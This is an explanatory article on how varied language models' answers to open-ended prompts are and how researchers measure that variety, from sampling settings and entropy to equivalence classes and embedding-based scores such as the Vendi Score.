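# Diversity and quality in open-ended text from language models, and how semantic diversity is measured

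## What output diversity is and how a model comes to vary its answers

Output diversity is how much a language model's texts differ from one another. It matters most for open-ended prompts, which have many acceptable answers, such as a request for a story, a slogan or a metaphor. When a user repeats such a prompt, the model usually writes a new text, but the new texts often express the same idea.

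A common example is the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models a version of it 50 times each. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this with 15 more recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and collected 750 answers. Another language model, Claude Fable 5, read each answer and recorded what it compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. Each of the 33 other comparisons, including a glacier, a calligrapher and a candle, appeared in at most 6% of the answers.

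### Sampling, temperature and top-p

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the step repeats. This is sampling. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

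P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Every possible answer to a prompt has some probability. These probabilities form the model's output distribution for that prompt, and each answer a user sees is one draw from it. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes the distribution as a tree in which every token opens a new set of branches. This helps explain how answers can vary and still be alike. Once "Time is a" has continued with "river", the remaining tokens can differ from draw to draw, but the result will still be a river metaphor.

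Two settings change the draw. Temperature, written t, divides every logit u before the conversion to probabilities, so that token l has probability exp(uₗ/t) / Σₖ exp(uₖ/t). Suppose that only three tokens could follow "Time is a", with logits of 3 for "river", 1 for "thief" and 0 for "weaver". The probabilities would be:

| Temperature | river | thief | weaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
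| 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |

A high temperature flattens the distribution and a low one sharpens it, but neither changes the order of the candidates, so "river" remains the most probable.

The other setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as nucleus sampling. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. In the example, with p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, it removes "weaver" and keeps "river" and "thief", with rescaled probabilities of 88.1% and 11.9%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "river" alone exceeds 0.9, so every draw would produce "river".

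Holtzman and colleagues cut the distribution because GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, produced incoherent text when they sampled from all of it. They blamed the tail, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often. Searching for the most probable text instead produced bland, repetitive prose, so some randomness was still necessary.

A diversity score therefore applies to a model only at particular settings. Schaeffer and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, as Jiang and colleagues had. For the Anthropic models they set only the temperature, because Anthropic advises against setting both. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which makes unlikely tokens less likely to be sampled.

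### Base models and post-training

Sampling settings reshape a distribution that training has already produced. Training first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Its 7-billion-parameter base model learned from 6 trillion tokens of general text and then from another 100 billion in a phase called midtraining. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, also describes a third phase that extends the length of text the model can handle. A base model continues a document and does not reliably answer a request, so given the metaphor prompt, it might well add a second writing exercise.

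Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with finished answers, which it learns to imitate. For the "Think" version of Olmo 3, which writes out its reasoning before answering, the developers used about 2.3 million examples generated by two other models.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Olmo 3 Think had about 200,000 such pairs.
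- Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model generate its own answers, scores each one with a reward, and makes high-scoring answers more probable. For Olmo 3 the reward is verifiable, meaning that a program can check the answer, as with the solution to a maths problem.

The order of training stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists one model, Apertus 1.5 8B, whose developers applied RL before DPO, and a variant of Olmo 3, "RL-Zero", that goes straight from the base model to RL. Such variants let researchers separate the effect of one stage from those of the others.

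### Five uses of the word "diversity"

Researchers use "diversity" in several senses. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) examined 269 papers with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title. Only 188 of them measured diversity, using roughly 80 different measures under more than 100 names. For language model outputs, the word can mean at least five different things.

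The most direct kind of output diversity is variation among answers to one prompt, as in the 50 time metaphors from a single model. Jiang and colleagues call a lack of it intra-model repetition. Variation across prompts is a separate kind, since a model might offer ten distinct metaphors for time and still reuse the same few images when the topic changes to love or hope. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, compares six studies of post-training and diversity and finds that some measured variation within a prompt, some across prompts, and one both, so they do not all address the same question.

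Variation across models means that different models answer the same prompt differently. Its absence is called inter-model homogeneity. A group of models can produce varied answers even if each model repeats itself, as long as they repeat different answers. If they all tend to give the same answer, a user gains little by switching models.

Some authors instead use "diversity" to mean a lack of repetition within one text. Holtzman and colleagues give an example in which GPT-2 repeated the name of a Mexican university many times, and they found that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. A single text can also contain several ideas. Of the 750 answers about time, 132 offered several metaphors to choose from instead of settling on one. Dhingra cites work by Lake and colleagues in which post-training made answers differ less from each other but increased the number of perspectives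 within each.

Finally, diversity may mean novelty relative to the training data, which requires comparing the output with a reference set of texts. Output can be diverse in the other senses without being novel, as when a model recites a hundred different published metaphors. The reverse is true of a model that keeps repeating one metaphor nobody had written before.

Variation among answers to one prompt and variation across models are the main subject from here on.

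### Variety, balance and disparity

Even for a single set of answers, "more diverse" can mean several things. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, reviewed the concept in fields from ecology to energy policy and found three recurring properties. Variety is the number of categories. Balance is how evenly the items fall into them. Disparity is how different the categories are. Increasing any one of these while holding the others constant increases diversity.

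Ten metaphors are enough to show all three:

| Ten answers | Categories | Entropy | Effective number | Distance between the ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 river, 5 thief | 2 | 0.693 | 2.00 | large |
| 9 river, 1 thief | 2 | 0.325 | 1.38 | large |
| 5 river, 5 stream | 2 | 0.693 | 2.00 | very small |

All three sets have the same variety. The second has poor balance, and the third has almost no disparity.

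The entropy column combines variety and balance. Shannon entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in category i. It is zero when all answers fall into the same category. With n categories, its maximum is ln n, reached when all are equally common. For the even split, H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.693. For the 9–1 split, H = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325.

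Entropy is hard to interpret because its unit is information. The exponential, e^H, converts it into an effective number of categories, which is the number of equally common answers that would give the same entropy. The even split has an effective number of e^0.693 = 2, and the 9–1 split has e^0.325 = 1.38, only slightly more than a single answer. van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, describes another advantage. Pooling two collections that have the same shares but no categories in common doubles the effective number. For example, nine rivers and one thief, pooled with nine weavers and one candle, give 2.77. The entropy rises from 0.325 to 1.018, which does not reflect this doubling.

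The effective number of metaphors for time depends on what is counted. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained 6.23 when they counted every metaphor in every answer, but 1.86 when they kept only the 617 answers that used a single metaphor. An even split between two metaphors would give a similar value, 2.00, yet 85.1% of those 617 answers compared time to a river, and the rest were scattered over several other images. An effective number should therefore be reported with the share of the most common answer.

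Neither entropy nor the effective number measures disparity. Both give the river-and-stream set the same score as the river-and-thief set, because they treat any two categories as wholly different. Stirling argues that disparity matters, since a community of twenty beetle species is less diverse than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. Someone also has to judge which differences matter before counting categories, because merging "river" and "stream" into one category lowers the effective number from 2 to 1. Stirling doubts that any single index could combine the three properties in a uniquely sound way, because there is no fixed rule for how much weight each should get.

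### Wording, structure and meaning

Answers can also differ at several levels. Lexical diversity concerns words and short word sequences. Structural diversity concerns form, such as grammar, the order of an argument, the plot of a story or the layout of a program. Semantic diversity concerns meaning. "Time is a river that carries everyone along" and "Time is a stream bearing us all away" share few words but have the same structure and idea. Replacing "river" with "thief" in the first sentence changes only one word but much of the meaning. "What flows past everyone and never turns back? Time" keeps the idea of the original sentence but changes its form.

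Software can count words directly, but it has to measure meaning indirectly, usually with an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text. The numbers are coordinates in a space with hundreds of dimensions or more, where similar texts lie close together. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* that these texts may be similar in meaning or in style, depending on the embedding model.

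Cosine similarity compares two embeddings by the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is one minus this value. Using an OpenAI embedding model, Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated prompts, and about 0.70 between answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. A river metaphor and a thief metaphor score as fairly close because they share a topic, a language, a rough length and a tone. A similarity of 0.70 is therefore not evidence of repetition unless it is compared with a baseline, the similarity expected if the model were not repeating itself.

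Diversity can rise at one level while falling at another. Karouzos and colleagues compared the Olmo 3 base model with the finished Think model on a set of story prompts. Post-training raised a measure of distinct word sequences from 0.23 to 0.80 but lowered the mean cosine distance between stories from 0.54 to 0.20.

### When variation is useful

Whether variation is good depends on the task, and Dhingra's review sorts tasks by their objective. In brainstorming and fiction, users want answers that differ, so similar answers are a failure. On contested questions, a model that always gives one view leaves out others that people reasonably hold. When a prompt leaves a character's background open, a model that always picks the majority group excludes everyone else. A factual question such as the capital of France has one answer, so any variation in its substance is an error. Applying safety rules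 also requires consistency.

Synthetic data, which is text that models generate to train other models, also benefits from variety. Estève and colleagues cite studies in which more diverse training data improved performance in parsing, question answering and maths. They also cite a study by Guo and colleagues in which each model was trained on the previous model's output, and the text became steadily less diverse.

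Many requests mix these objectives. Dhingra gives the example of a user who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The medical facts and safe doses should be the same every time, but the suggested treatments should cover a wide range. Similarly, two programs may differ in structure as long as both produce the correct result. A question that looks factual can also have more than one right answer. For example, "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" allows both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, depending on the date.

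Too little variation is usually called mode collapse, a term from research on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. A mode is a peak in the distribution of the training data, such as one digit in a collection of handwritten numerals. A collapsed generator might draw convincing threes and sevens but never any other digit. Rios-Sialer notes that the term became looser when researchers applied it to language models, and it now covers various ways of losing diversity. Here it means that a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers although many others would be acceptable. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France has not collapsed, because no other answer is correct.

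## When two outputs count as the same answer

Counting different answers requires deciding which differences matter, as with the river and stream metaphors. Many diversity measures make this decision with a rule that sorts outputs into equivalence classes, groups of outputs treated as the same answer. They then count the classes or compute their entropy. A different rule can change the score even when the outputs stay the same.

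### Benefit to a user

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 1,100 prompts that different people would answer differently. The researchers wrote 100 by hand, asking for random choices (a roll of a 20-sided die), facts with many correct answers (a capital city in Africa), creative writing, or opinions. The other 1,000 come from real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o selected prompts that allow several good answers, and its choices matched human labels on 85 of the 100 prompts that the researchers checked. Eight of the researchers also answered each handwritten prompt for comparison.

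They define sameness as functional equivalence. Two outputs are different if and only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. Changing only the tone, style or length does not make an answer new.

To apply this rule automatically, the researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs by hand. They used 1,000 pairs to fine-tune DeBERTa-v3-large, a small language model that classifies text instead of writing it. On the other 100 pairs, the classifier agreed with the human label 79% of the time, although an appendix gives 71%. The researchers also tried word-overlap scores, an embedding-based score and fine-tuned OpenAI models, but DeBERTa came closest to human judgment.

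The classifier only compares pairs, so a second procedure turns its decisions into classes:

1. The first output starts a class.
2. The software compares each later output with one randomly chosen member of every existing class.
3. If the classifier finds a match, the output joins the first matching class. Otherwise it starts a new one.

Distinct-k is the number of classes among k outputs. Zhang and colleagues use ten outputs per prompt, sampled at a temperature of 1. Distinct-k doesn't measure how evenly the outputs are spread across the classes. A separate utility score also accounts for quality.

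### Mutual entailment

Semantic entropy uses a logical test instead. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, put two answers in the same class if each entails the other in the context of the question. The context is necessary because "Paris" is not a statement on its own, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris". A DeBERTa model trained to recognise entailment checks both directions.

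The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, and semantic entropy is the Shannon entropy of the class probabilities.

In an example from the paper, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. If these count as three different answers, the entropy is 0.94 and the effective number of answers is 2.6. Merging the two Paris answers leaves two classes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.33 and the effective number to 1.4.

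Kuhn and colleagues wanted to detect when a model is unsure. If its answers to a factual question differ widely in meaning, it probably does not know the answer. For an open-ended prompt, the same calculation measures variety. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a discrete version, which replaces the probability of each class with the share of sampled answers that fall in it, so it works even when a company does not reveal its model's probabilities.

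Entailment models do well on short, factual answers. Kuhn and colleagues hand-labelled 300 answers to trivia questions, and their method classified 92.7% of them correctly. At a temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsensical, its accuracy fell to 61%.

Longer texts are harder to compare, because two paragraphs can agree on most points without entailing each other. In *Intent Factored Generation*, Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues (2025) noticed that entailment models often classified every pair of long sentences as different. They relaxed the rule by asking a general-purpose language model whether two outputs were similar, with a prompt that defined similarity for the task. The results depended on which model they used. Across 400 sets of 15 outputs, the correlation was 0.66 between entropies based on Qwen-8B and Llama-8B, but only 0.31 between those based on Llama-8B and Gemma3-12B.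 Ahmed and colleagues describe the measurements as consistent across models, which overstates the agreement between Llama-8B and Gemma3-12B.

Another variant, in *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), forms classes from distances between embeddings instead of using an entailment model. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares human-made classes with those produced by a general-purpose language model, a specialised entailment model and embedding distances. None of the three methods came closest to the human classes on every measure of agreement.

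### Program behaviour

Researchers can run computer programs and compare what they do. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) turned 108 competitive programming problems into open-ended tasks. Each prompt describes the input, such as lists of four real numbers, and lets the model decide what to compute from it. Two programs are equivalent if they give identical outputs on every test input, so a loop and a recursive function that compute the same sum count as one answer. Programs that crash or return nothing do not count, which makes this a measure of effective semantic diversity.

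Entailment is a poor substitute for running the code. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,711 coding problems in Python, Java and SQL. The entailment model put nearly all programs for a problem into a single class, regardless of what the programs did. The models that separated every pair of long sentences made the opposite error.

Bouchard and colleagues then asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether two programs would produce the same outputs for all valid inputs. They checked its classes by running the programs and found that over 93% of the groupings were correct. It more often made the opposite mistake of separating equivalent programs, which affected 10–18% of the Python programs and possibly as many as 42–45% of the SQL queries. These errors make a set of programs look more diverse than it is.

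### Labels of content

A researcher can also choose one property in advance and have a language model label each output for it. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with metaphors about time, labeling each one by what it compared time to. Jiang and colleagues had reported that the metaphors formed two clusters, "a river" and "a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues point out that labels can test this claim directly because it is about content.

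Labels show why two outputs are in the same class, which is harder to see from a classifier's decision. Whether two outputs count as the same answer still depends on how specific the labels are and which property they record. For example, "Time is a river that heals" and "Time is a river that drowns us" are the same answer if the label is the image, but different answers if it is the attitude towards time.

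### Four hard cases

The rules disagree most on outputs that are partly alike. The table shows how each would treat four such pairs.

| Pair of outputs | Benefit to a user | Mutual entailment | Identical test results | Content label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same plot, new character names | same | different | not applicable | same, if the label is the plot |
| Long answers that differ in one detail | depends on the detail | different | not applicable | same, unless the label is that detail |
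| A menu of five ideas, and one of those ideas alone | depends on which comes first | different | not applicable | partial overlap |
| Two programs that differ only on an untested input | different, if that input matters to the user | unreliable for code | same | depends on the label |

Zhang and colleagues treat two stories that differ only in their characters' names as functionally equivalent, because a reader who has seen one gains little from the other. But a story in which Anna finds a ring does not entail one in which Maria finds it, so a diversity measure based on strict entailment would count them as different answers.

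Farquhar and colleagues found a real case in which answers differed by a single detail. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 Chat sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so their method put the answers in separate classes and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain. They conclude that the right grouping depends on context. A historian might need the exact day, while most people asking would not.

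Even functional equivalence is ambiguous when a single response offers a menu of ideas. A user who has read a menu of five slogans gains nothing from a second response that repeats one of them, but a user who read that one slogan first would benefit from the other four. Distinct-k also counts a menu as one answer, so a model that puts five ideas into every response can score 1 out of 10. Labels can record all five ideas, but then someone has to decide whether to count ideas or responses.

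Running two programs on a set of test inputs can't establish that they behave alike on every input. Two sorting functions might agree on every list in the tests, yet one might crash on an empty list that wasn't tested. Shypula and colleagues accept this risk because counting different programs as the same can only lower the measured diversity. More tests would reduce the risk but could not remove it, since Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike.

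### When sameness is not transitive

A rule sorts outputs into non-overlapping groups only if it is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Rules that require identical test results, or the same single label, are transitive. A rule that allows several labels per output and requires only one shared label is not. For example, an output labeled "river" and "thief" matches one labeled "thief" and "weaver", which matches one labeled "weaver" and "candle", but the first and last share no label.

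Learned rules can fail in the same way. A classifier may accept small differences that add up to a large one, or it may misjudge one of the three pairs. As Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge, there may therefore be no unique set of classes.

Some relaxed rules are not transitive even when the classifier makes no mistakes. For short claims in biographies, Farquhar and colleagues treated two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Suppose that a model gives three answers about BSkyB:

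- A: "1 October 1998"
- B: "1998"
- C: "3 March 1998"

A entails B and C entails B, so B matches both. A and C contradict each other, so they do not match. The number of classes now depends on the procedure:

| Procedure | Number of classes |
|---|---|
| Compare each new answer with the first member of each class, in the order B, A, C | 1 |
| The same procedure, in the order A, B, C | 2 |
| Compare with a random member of each class, in the order A, B, C | 1 or 2, with equal probability |
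| Compare all pairs and merge everything linked by a match | 1 |

In the order A, B, C, answer B joins A's class. C does not match A, the first member of that class, so it starts a new one. If B comes first, A and C both match it, and all three answers form one class. Two of the six possible orders give one class, and the other four give two. Strict mutual entailment would give three classes, because B ("1998") does not entail the date in A or C.

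Ahmed and colleagues use the last procedure in the table, which finds connected components. Its result does not depend on the order of the answers, but it can join answers that have little in common. If ten answers form a chain in which each one matches only its neighbours, this procedure puts all ten in one class. Comparing each answer with the first member of each class gives four or five classes, depending on the order.

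How much this matters in practice is less clear. Kuhn and colleagues saw no noticeable problem, but they studied short factual answers, where sameness is usually obvious. Bouchard and colleagues shuffled their programs ten times and formed the classes again each time. Scores from different runs correlated above 0.94 in 10 of 12 settings. This is reassuring because the scores were meant to rank programs by how likely they are to be correct. But the number of classes could still vary between runs, and stories and arguments have more borderline cases than programs do.

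### How classification errors change the count

Even when true sameness is transitive, a classifier's mistakes can bias the count. An accuracy of 79% means that about one comparison in five is wrong, and sorting ten outputs can take up to 45 comparisons. The effect is easiest to calculate for two extreme sets, assuming that every comparison has an independent 21% chance of error in either direction:

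| Ten outputs | True count | Average count, adding outputs one by one | Average count, connected components |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same idea | 1 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| All different ideas | 10 | 5.4 | 2.5 |

In the first row, the second output has a 21% chance of wrongly starting a new class, and so does each later output while there is only one class. The chance that all nine outputs after the first join that class is 0.79⁹, or 12%. Once there are two classes, an output starts a third only if the classifier wrongly separates it from both, with probability 0.21² = 4.4%. The number of classes therefore tends to stop at two or three.

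When all ten outputs are different, the tenth may be compared with nine existing classes, and a single false match is enough to place it in one of them. The chance of correctly counting ten classes is about 1 in 40,000. Errors therefore raise the measured diversity of repetitive models and lower that of varied ones, which shrinks the difference between them. Grouping outputs by connected components is barely affected by false separations but very sensitive to false matches, because one wrong link merges two whole groups.

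The classifier's real errors do not follow this simple pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 classes out of ten on NoveltyBench, below the 2.1 that the calculation predicts for ten outputs that express the same idea. The classifier must therefore make fewer mistakes than average on near-identical outputs and more on pairs that are harder to judge. Correcting the published counts would require separate rates of false matches and false separations, ideally for each type of prompt.

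### Semantic entropy compared with other measures

If semantic entropy measures diversity, it should be related to other diversity measures. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, using practical problems solved with everyday objects (MacGyver), research ideas (HypoGen) and stories (BookMIA). At each step of a solution, they sampled ten possible next steps and computed their semantic entropy.

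The table compares semantic entropy with the cosine similarity of embeddings and with three measures of wording. Self-BLEU measures how much the outputs reuse each other's word sequences. Distinct-1 and Distinct-2, which are unrelated to distinct-k, measure the share of single words and word pairs, respectively, that are not repeats. More diverse outputs should have lower similarity and Self-BLEU but higher Distinct scores. For each measure, the table gives the range of rank correlations with semantic entropy across GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and two modes of Qwen3 32B.

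| Measure | Expected sign | MacGyver | HypoGen | BookMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | negative | −0.46 to −0.05 | −0.56 to −0.34 | −0.26 to −0.02 |
| Self-BLEU | negative | −0.48 to +0.12 | −0.44 to −0.17 | −0.46 to −0.06 |
| Distinct-1 | positive | −0.24 to +0.38 | +0.18 to +0.57 | −0.01 to +0.39 |
| Distinct-2 | positive | −0.14 to +0.45 | +0.21 to +0.53 | −0.02 to +0.46 |

For research ideas, all the correlations had the expected sign, but none was strong. For the practical problems, the sign reversed for Llama 3.1 8B on all three word-based measures, meaning that more varied wording went with lower semantic entropy. For stories by Qwen3 in its "thinking" mode, semantic entropy had almost no relation to any of the four measures.

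Tan and colleagues argue that this is to be expected, since meaning and wording differ and a measure that always agreed with word counts would be redundant. But classification errors would also weaken the correlations. Their entailment model was right on 78.1% of 55 hand-labelled pairs from MacGyver, and the five alternatives they tried scored between 47% and 73%. Correlations alone cannot distinguish the effect of these errors from a real difference between meaning and wording.

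A more informative test compares the measures with human judgments. Three annotators read solutions to 50 MacGyver problems and chose which of two models had the broader range of ideas. Semantic entropy agreed with the majority at a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Cosine similarity between embeddings reached 0.49, and the word-based measures between 0.34 and 0.37. Computing semantic entropy along five solution paths instead of one lowered its kappa to 0.48, which is still above the word-based measures but slightly below cosine similarity.

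The number of samples also limits semantic entropy, which cannot exceed ln n for n equally weighted outputs. This maximum is 2.08 for eight outputs, 2.30 for ten and 2.71 for fifteen. Ahmed and colleagues note that small samples also tend to underestimate the true entropy, so comparisons need the same number of outputs per model. In the MacGyver tests, the averages for 14 models ranged from 1.96 to 2.19, equivalent to roughly seven to nine equally common ideas out of ten. These averages are close to the maximum of 2.30, which leaves little room to tell the most varied models apart.

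## Measuring spread with embeddings

Sorting outputs into classes forces a yes-or-no decision about every pair. Embeddings allow degrees of difference, so a river metaphor can lie closer to a stream than to a thief. The procedure has three steps:

1. An embedding model, also called an encoder, converts each output into a vector.
2. Software computes the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors. Ten outputs form 45 pairs.
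3. A formula reduces the similarities to one number.

Measuring spread with embeddings doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which outputs count as the same. But the score depends on the encoder and the formula, and either can cause it to miss a difference that a reader would notice.

### Mean pairwise distance and the Vendi Score

The simplest formula averages the cosine distances. For n outputs, where sᵢⱼ is the similarity of outputs i and j:

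Mean pairwise distance = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σᵢ<ⱼ (1 − sᵢⱼ)

The result is 0 if all outputs are identical and 1 if every pair is unrelated, with vectors at right angles.

The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2023, is an effective number that needs no categories. The similarities form an n × n matrix with ones on its diagonal. After division by n, the eigenvalues λ of this matrix add up to 1. Each eigenvalue is the share of the set that lies along one of several perpendicular directions, and these shares take the place of category shares in the entropy formula:

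Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

It ranges from 1, when all outputs are identical, to n, when every pair is unrelated.

Suppose a model gives ten answers: five copies of one text and five copies of another, unrelated text. Of the 45 pairs, 20 contain identical texts, at distance 0, and 25 contain unrelated texts, at distance 1. The mean pairwise distance is 25/45, or 5/9. In the similarity matrix, each group forms a 5 × 5 block of ones, whose only nonzero eigenvalue is 5. Dividing the matrix by the number of answers, 10, gives two eigenvalues of 0.5, so the Vendi Score is exp(−2 × 0.5 ln 0.5) = 2.

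A second model gives ten different answers, and every pair has a similarity of 4/9, so the mean pairwise distance is again 5/9. One eigenvalue, (1 + 9 × 4/9)/10 = 0.5, corresponds to the direction that all ten answers share. The other nine are (1 − 4/9)/10 = 1/18 each. The entropy is 0.5 ln 2 + 9 × (1/18) × ln 18 = 0.5 ln 36 = ln 6, so the Vendi Score is 6.

A user would get two different texts from the first model and ten from the second, yet the mean pairwise distance is the same because, for a fixed number of texts, it depends only on the length of the average vector and not on how the embeddings are arranged around it. If each of the n embeddings has length 1 and m is their average, the mean pairwise distance equals n/(n − 1) × (1 − |m|²), and |m|² is 0.5 in both sets.

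The Vendi Score separates the two models, but a score of 6 doesn't mean there are six ideas. Twelve answers consisting of six unrelated texts, each given twice, would also score 6. The score combines the number of distinct texts with how far apart they are, so a change in either can change it. It also has to be compared with a baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different ideas for the same prompt typically have a similarity of 0.70. If every pair among ten answers had that similarity, the Vendi Score would be only 3.2.

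### Twenty-one measures in four families

Researchers have proposed many other formulas, often under inconsistent names. Su and colleagues found that "Remote-Clique" means the sum of the pairwise distances in one paper and their mean in another. They also found at least two other names for the sum. They collected 21 measures and sorted them into four families by what each one computes.

| Family | Measures | What they compute | Example |
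|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 8 | A summary of the pairwise distances | Chamfer Distance: the average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour |
| Geometry | 6 | The size or shape of the cloud of points | Cluster Inertia: the total squared distance from texts to the centres of their clusters |
| Distribution | 5 | How the points are distributed in the space | Vendi Score |
| Graph | 2 | Properties of a network that links the texts | MST Dispersion: the total length of the shortest network that connects all texts |

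The other graph measure is Graph Entropy. For each text, it divides the distances to all other texts by their total and computes the Shannon entropy of the resulting shares. It then adds up the entropies of all texts. The score is high when each text is about equally far from all the others.

Applying five of the measures to the two example models, and to a third that produces ten near-copies, shows how differently they behave:

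| Measure | Two unrelated texts, five copies each | Ten texts, all pairs at similarity 4/9 | Ten near-copies, all pairs at similarity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| Vendi Score | 2.00 | 6.00 | 1.07 |
| Chamfer Distance | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| MST Dispersion | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.09 |
| Graph Entropy | 16.1 | 22.0 | 22.0 |

Chamfer Distance is zero for the first model because every text has an exact copy. Graph Entropy has a more serious weakness because it uses only relative distances. Shrinking all the distances by the same factor leaves the score unchanged, and ten near-copies get the highest possible value. A model that only produces slight rewordings of one text could therefore score as high as a model with ten separate ideas.

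### Testing the measures on variety, balance and disparity

Su and colleagues also built a benchmark, EmbDivBench, to find out which measures respond to each of Stirling's three properties. For each property they made a series of five datasets in which only that property changed:

- Variety: the number of categories rises from 10 to 50.
- Balance: the number of categories stays at 50, but their shares range from equal to very uneven. In the most uneven dataset, one category holds half of the items and the next four hold 30%.
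- Disparity: the 50 categories belong to between 10 and 50 broader groups. With fewer groups, more of the categories are closely related.

Every dataset has 10,000 items. One form of the benchmark uses artificial points in a 384-dimensional space, where the researchers control the structure exactly. The other uses Wikipedia sentences embedded with MiniLM, a small encoder, with topics as categories and broader domains as groups. A measure's score is the rank correlation between its values and the true order of the five datasets, averaged over five random versions.

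Six measures, including mean pairwise distance, the Vendi Score and Graph Entropy, reached a correlation of at least 0.9 for all three properties on the artificial data, but none did on Wikipedia sentences. There, the average correlation across the three properties was 0.88 for Graph Entropy, 0.85 for Cluster Inertia, 0.82 for Chamfer Distance and 0.77 for the Vendi Score. The average for mean pairwise distance was roughly half what it was on the artificial data. Disparity was the hardest property to detect. No measure responded to only one property, so a higher score doesn't show which kind of diversity increased.

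Some of the difficulty comes from the sentences, since 17.9% of the 750 that one of the researchers checked were not about their assigned topic. Domains also reflect distance in meaning imperfectly. For example, the related topics "History of mathematics" and "Mathematician" belong to different domains. But these problems affect all the measures, and mean pairwise distance still did worse than several others.

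Mean pairwise distance changes little when a set that already covers many topics gains more. In a large set with k equally common and unrelated topics, it is about 1 − 1/k, which gives 0.90 for ten topics and 0.98 for fifty. Noise in real embeddings can easily hide a difference of 0.08. The Vendi Score for the same sets would rise from 10 to 50.

A similar flattening appears in real text. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, a paper that presents software for computing these measures, sampled 1,000 lines of text from a growing number of sources:

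| Sources | Vendi Score | Mean pairwise distance | Graph Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 90.1 | 0.812 | 6,898.4 |
| News, research abstracts | 137.6 | 0.917 | 6,897.5 |
| News, research abstracts, GitHub | 178.8 | 0.941 | 6,900.9 |
| News, research abstracts, GitHub, YouTube | 202.7 | 0.952 | 6,902.2 |

Adding the fourth source raised the Vendi Score by 13% but the mean pairwise distance by only 1%. Adding the second source to the first slightly lowered Graph Entropy, and all four Graph Entropy values are within 0.2% of 6,906.8, the maximum for 1,000 texts.

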